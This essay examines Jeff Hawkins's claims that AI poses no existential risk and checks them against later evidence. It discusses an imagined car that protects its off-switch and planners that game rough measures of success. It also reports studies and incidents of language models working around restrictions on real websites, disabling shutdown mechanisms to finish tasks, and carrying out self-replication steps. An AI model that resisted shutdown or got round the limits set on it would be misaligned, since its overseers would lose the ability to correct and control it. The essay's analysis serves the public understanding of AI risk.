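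The conclusion holds only if the car knows that it has a switch and that people might use it, can do something about this without too great a drawback, and has a goal that gives no weight to the owner's change of mind. The problem does not arise with ordinary driving software, which knows nothing about its owner's intentions. Hawkins's car would know about them, because he wants it to learn about its owner and the world. As he says, a better model of the world adds no desires, but it lets the car find more ways of getting what its goal requires, including some that its designers would hate.

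The obvious fix is to change the goal so that obeying the owner also counts as success, but this is hard to get right. If being switched off scores lower than arriving, the car still has some reason to protect the switch. If it scores the same, a car stuck in heavy traffic has a reason to annoy its owner into switching it off. There are better ideas, such as the machines Stuart Russell favours, which are unsure what their owners want and therefore treat an owner's attempt to switch them off as useful information. But these are research proposals, and someone still has to make them work in a machine that learns.

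### Who chooses the goals

Even people who accept most of Hawkins's theory of the neocortex have argued that a useful machine needs goals, so somebody has to install them, and that nobody yet knows how to do that safely.

The difficulty shows in Hawkins's own picture of the brain, an imagined conversation about tigers in which the neocortex proposes plans and the old brain approves or vetoes them. A machine built the same way needs a part that judges plans. If that part understands the world well enough to judge wisely, it is itself an intelligent system that needs goals, which raises the same problem again. If it is a simple program, it cannot understand most of the plans, so it has to use some rough measure of success, such as the distance to the airport, and a clever planner will find unintended ways to score well.

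Plans with many steps create a further problem. A simple judge that values arriving at the airport must also learn to value charging the battery and avoiding roadworks, because these lead to arrival. Over time it learns to value many such things, and some of them may no longer serve the original goal. Similarly, evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar meant energy, and they now satisfy it with diet cola, which provides almost none. Hawkins devotes a section of his book to how the neocortex can thwart the old brain, and he approves of this. He does not explain why an artificial neocortex would follow the drives its engineers gave it more reliably than the human neocortex follows those of the old brain.

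Hawkins's best reply is that engineers choose the goals and can build in safeguards. Fridman thought AI systems would sometimes need to refuse orders, and Hawkins agreed. He returned to the book's example of a car that brakes for an obstacle, and pointed out that engineers had programmed the car to do this rather than leaving it to decide. He argued that an intelligent machine would sometimes ignore its owner in the same way, but never because it had invented its own goals. If it misbehaved, he said, people could change the design or stop making it.

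This is a serious answer for machines with narrow tasks, short trips and few ways to affect the world. A car that can only steer, brake and accelerate can do little to stop someone from switching it off. Engineers have also made many dangerous machines safe through patient work, and Hawkins is right that people often talk as if nobody would try.

But an automatic brake works partly because nothing else in the car works against it. Safeguarding against a planner with a different goal is harder, because the planner can model the safeguard and look for ways around it. Hawkins's reply also assumes that engineers can specify exactly what they want, put it into a system that learns, and check that it is still there afterwards. He called this an interesting problem and then moved on. If the problem is unsolved, saying that "designers choose the goals" describes the work that remains but gives no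 reason to think it will go well.

### From 2019 to 2021

Hawkins held the same core position before and after the book was published. In both Fridman interviews he said that intelligence belongs to the neocortex, that drives come from elsewhere, and that an engineered virus is a much greater danger than AI. In 2019 he told Fridman that people should regulate things that reproduce, such as bacteria and computer viruses, and in 2021 he applied the same idea to robots that build robots.

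Hawkins sounded more worried in 2021, but mostly his emphasis had changed. He was "totally worried" about AI in August 2021, but he had already listed privacy, propaganda and weapons two years earlier, and both times he distinguished these from extinction. His views changed more substantially when he began to discuss complete machines. In 2019 he asked why anyone would build a system with drives, and described a system that sat "in a trance thinking about mathematics". By 2021 he accepted that a useful machine would need goals and safeguards, which brought him much closer to the question he and his critics disagree on.

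He had also become more confident about timing. His earlier forecast had depended on winning over other scientists, but in 2021 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he knew the steps, had a roadmap and faced only engineering problems. He said the work didn't need another few decades of thought. A shorter timeline leaves less time to work out how to give such machines safe goals.

Hawkins also discussed a new subject from his book, the survival of human knowledge. He told Fridman that he did not want humanity to die out, but that if the two of them were the last people on Earth, he would feel better knowing that intelligent machines had left the planet with everything people had learned. He thought of such machines as offspring. To last for thousands of years unattended, they would have to protect and repair themselves and eventually build their own replacements, which is very close to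 the kind of system he had just said no one should ever create.

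## Statements since ChatGPT, compared with how AI systems have behaved

Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Hawkins's reassurances about AI risk concerned machines that did not yet exist. Millions of people then began talking to a program that seemed intelligent. It ran on a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text, and contained nothing like a cortical column. Hawkins did not consider it intelligent, so he saw no reason to rethink his view of risk.

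### The Jiemian interview

When Sima asked whether ChatGPT was really AI, Hawkins said no. He said chatbots "only know the statistics of text", whereas people learn by moving, touching things and seeing what happens. He thought recent progress came mostly from larger datasets, not new algorithms. He expected chatbots to become as ordinary as calculators, and said ChatGPT would "forever be limited" because it could not move and interact with the world.

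Numenta's website has a page called "Q&A with Jeff Hawkins on ChatGPT, the Brain, and the Future of AI". A user in the forum thread *Seeking a Jeff Hawkins quote* copied four sentences from that page, and they match Jiemian's text except for one comma. The page and Jiemian's text are almost certainly the same interview, probably from 2023, so they count as one statement.

Hawkins relied on his book when he assured Sima that AI "will not turn on us". But the book's argument is about machines with an artificial neocortex, and he had just explained that ChatGPT is not such a machine. His reassurance about chatbots therefore needs a different basis, such as the interview's suggestion that they understand too little to be dangerous. Unlike his claim about drives, that claim about ability can become outdated because language models keep improving.

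Hawkins also had a commercial interest in these systems. He told Sima that Numenta's technology "greatly lowers the cost" of running language models and reduces the energy they use. In June 2024, Semafor's *The Gates Foundation backs an AI wildcard* said the company earned revenue by selling machine-learning services to businesses with Intel and other partners. The foundation had just given Numenta $2.7 million for its other line of work, software based on Hawkins's theory of the brain. A 2023 Fortune essay written from inside Numenta mentions that the company also owned part of Cortical.io, a small firm that used Numenta's technology.

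It is hard to say which way this interest would push him. A company that helps customers run language models gains nothing when its founder calls them unintelligent, so he was speaking against his own business in that respect. But his project offers an alternative to deep learning (the training of large neural networks, which language models depend on), and it gains if people think deep learning is a dead end. Both businesses benefit if the public isn't afraid of AI. These interests don't explain where his view came from, since he had denied the danger for years before there were language models to sell services for.

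### The 2024 essay

In November 2024 Hawkins set out his case against deep learning in an essay for the business magazine Fast Company, which Fast Company Middle East also published as *For truly intelligent AI, we need to mimic the brain’s sensorimotor principles*. He was answering Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had written that AI would make the discovery of all of physics commonplace. Hawkins called such claims "absurd". He argued that finishing physics, if it is possible at all, would take decades or centuries of building experiments, some of them in space. He had used the same argument against an intelligence explosion since 2008.

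Hawkins divided every learning system into the data it learns from, the model it forms and the output it produces. He complained that AI researchers judge progress by output, such as a win at chess. He wanted people to look at a system's data and model to find out what it will be able to do, why it fails "or what risks it presents".

ChatGPT's data were text, and Hawkins inferred two limits from this. First, the system could not check what it had read, whereas a person who reads that all dogs have purple fur can go and look at some dogs. Second, deep learning "can't discover new knowledge". He said ChatGPT could read every scientific paper ever written and still not know whether there was life on Mars, because somebody has to go there and find out. He argued that AlphaFold, the deep learning system that predicts the shapes of proteins, was not an exception, because its answers were in some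 sense already in the data, which came from thousands of experiments by people.

According to Hawkins, a brain can check its beliefs because it predicts what it will sense after each movement and corrects its model when a prediction is wrong. He expected AI built this way, which he calls sensorimotor AI, to replace deep learning as the central technology, though deep learning would still be used for particular jobs such as language.

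The Mars example is weaker than it looks, because a human scientist who read every paper but never left the library wouldn't know the answer either. The more important question is whether a system can work out which measurement would settle the matter and get a person or machine to make it. The purple dogs example is stronger, because a model that has only read about dogs depends on the honesty of its sources. But this limit applies to a program that only answers questions. A language model that can write and run code quickly finds out whether the code works.

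His advice to ignore output is also odd for judging risk, because any harm to people comes from what a system does. Knowing how the system learns may help predict its behavior.

### Machines that outlive people

According to Life With Machines' summary of his podcast interview with the writer Baratunde Thurston, Hawkins dismissed deep learning as "fancy pattern matching" but predicted that AI modelled on the brain would eventually surpass human intelligence. He was by then working full time on brain-based AI. In January 2025 Numenta announced that the Thousand Brains Project, which develops software for this kind of AI, had become an independent non-profit.

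At about the same time, he and the project's director, Viviane Clay, appeared on The Jim Rutt Show in the episode *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory*. Hawkins told Rutt that brain-like machines would be extremely capable, fast and strong, and would act in the physical world instead of sitting on a server. He dismissed as nonsense the idea that they would run out of control and take over, and he thought Nick Bostrom was badly wrong in *Superintelligence*. As in 2021, he said the risk lay in how people used the machines, and that people had to be careful about the goals they gave them.

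He also repeated the hope he had described to Fridman, that machines would preserve human knowledge if people died out. His advisers had told him to leave the future of humanity out of *A Thousand Brains*, and he had insisted on keeping it in. He said that Earth would one day become uninhabitable and that human biology was probably stuck here. He thought people could try to preserve both biology and knowledge, though he saw a conflict between them.

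Daniel Faggella interviewed Hawkins about the same wish in The Trajectory's *Building a Knowledge-Preserving AGI to Live Beyond Us*. The interview is part of a series about a "worthy successor", meaning a posthuman intelligence that deserves to steer the future after humanity.

Hawkins accepts that machines may outlive people. This is consistent with his denial that AI is an existential risk, because he denies that machines will cause human extinction and thinks of them as heirs in case something else does. But he values knowledge over biology, and someone who thinks the best part of humanity could survive in machines has less to lose from extinction than someone who cares mainly about the people.

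The idea of an heir is also hard to reconcile with Hawkins's account of goals. He told Rutt that somebody has to give a machine its goals. Once people are gone, nobody is left to do that or to correct a goal that turns out badly. An archive could manage without goals, but the successor in Faggella's series is supposed to steer the future, so it would have to decide for itself what to do next for a very long time.

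Hawkins is last known to have discussed these questions in his interviews with Rutt and Thurston, which listeners were discussing on the Thousand Brains Project forum in February and March 2025. His last known public statement of any kind is a December 2025 video, Thousand Brains Project's *2025/12* (2025). In it he reviews the project's principles and its goals for 2026, such as building a platform and attracting more contributors. The video's outline has no item on risk. When Microsoft Research's *Will machines ever be intelligent?* (2026) brought together experts in March to debate whether language models are intelligent, Numenta's chief executive, Subutai Ahmad, spoke for the brain-based approach. He admitted that nobody at Numenta had expected the work to take as long as it has.

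Hawkins has therefore not responded publicly to the events of 2026, which bear on three of his claims.

### Ability without "intelligence"

Hawkins's claim that language models are not intelligent is partly a matter of definition. He judges a machine's intelligence by how it works, so no test score could change his mind. But he also predicted what such models would be unable to do, and those predictions can be checked.

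In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. By November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. A chatbot that could only "play back text", as Hawkins put it to Sima, would not finish tasks that take a programmer three working days.

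The tasks mostly involve software, and a system that succeeds half the time is not reliable. METR's figures also don't cover cooking and cleaning, which Hawkins gave as examples of what a personal assistant should do.

Mathematics is a more direct test of his statement that deep learning cannot discover anything new. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, posted a five-page paper that settled the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every well-behaved linear transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of that space into itself. An internal Claude model found one that does not. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, a formal version of the proof passed computer proof checkers.

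Hawkins might reply, as he did about AlphaFold, that the answer was in some sense already there, but by that standard no mathematician has ever discovered anything, because every theorem is already contained in its axioms. His Mars example still holds, since a proof requires no trip to collect data. But in 2019 he had looked forward to brain-like machines that would be brilliant mathematicians, and language models have achieved this instead.

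This doesn't prove that AI systems understand the world as people do, but it undermines the claim that they are too limited to be dangerous. A program that can do days of skilled work on a computer can also use that skill to cause harm, whether or not it counts as intelligent.

### How fast AI improves AI

Hawkins argued in 2008 and 2015 that there would be no intelligence explosion, because learning takes experience and growth runs into physical limits. The best evidence on this claim comes from inside AI companies and is mixed.

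METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

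Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, with no significant acceleration, even though AI was writing most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). In an interview reported by The News International in November 2026, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

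Neither company has seen an explosion. A doubled pace of progress falls far short of machines that redesign themselves overnight, and Google's October figures are roughly what Hawkins would have predicted. They show that AI can write most of a company's code without speeding up its progress much, presumably because something else, such as computing power or human judgement, limits that progress.

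METR's estimate is harder to reconcile with Hawkins's view, and Amdahl's law, the formula for the gain from speeding up part of a job, shows why. If a share f of the work cannot be sped up, the overall speed-up cannot exceed 1/f. Suppose AI accounts for a little more than half of Anthropic's gain, and would alone have made research about 1.5 times as fast. Then the share of the work that AI cannot speed up is at most two-thirds. If it is close to two-thirds, the gains are nearly over, but if it is a twentieth, research could become up to twenty times as fast as without AI. Two data points from two companies are not enough to tell which is the case. But they do show that AI has started to speed up AI research in at least one place, using systems that learn mostly from text and not from moving about in the world.

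### Goals that nobody chose

The most important claim for Hawkins's position is that machines will have no unwanted goals unless people put them in. In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work, including on sites belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

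*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) found that several leading models sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. On self-replication, which Hawkins considers the real danger, the UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) found that models at the time could do many of the necessary steps but struggled to set up lasting copies.

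These cases do not show that a language model hates its makers or fears death. The shutdown experiments were artificial, and a model may simply have put its task ahead of an instruction about shutdown. But that is enough to cause trouble, and according to the argument from instrumental convergence, a machine with an ordinary task would behave this way even without an old brain.

Hawkins could say that people did put these tendencies in, since companies train their models partly by rewarding finished tasks, and a model that finds ways around obstacles will finish more of them. This is probably right, but it makes his claim much less reassuring. "Unless we put them in" seems to imply that engineers will know what they have put in, but they may put in an unwanted goal by accident and find out months later.

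Hawkins's argument is about machines built like the neocortex, so none of this strictly refutes it. But the argument also offers no assurance about language models, which are the systems companies are selling. If systems he calls unintelligent can pursue aims their makers don't want, then intelligence in his sense is not what people need to worry about.

Hawkins could argue that the evidence favours his approach. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people who lie, scheme and try to stay alive, while a machine that learned by touching coffee cups would not pick up these habits. This is a real advantage, but it doesn't deal with habits that come from the task itself. Hawkins told Rutt about a robot on Mars that needs a screwdriver, doesn't have one and tries a nail clipper instead. He wants machines that improvise like this. The robot will also need to learn that some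 obstacles, perhaps including a locked door, are not problems for it to solve, and somebody has to work out how to teach it that. His own project had not reached that stage when he spoke to Rutt. Its software, called Monty, could learn and recognise objects by moving a sensor over them, but it could do little to change its surroundings.
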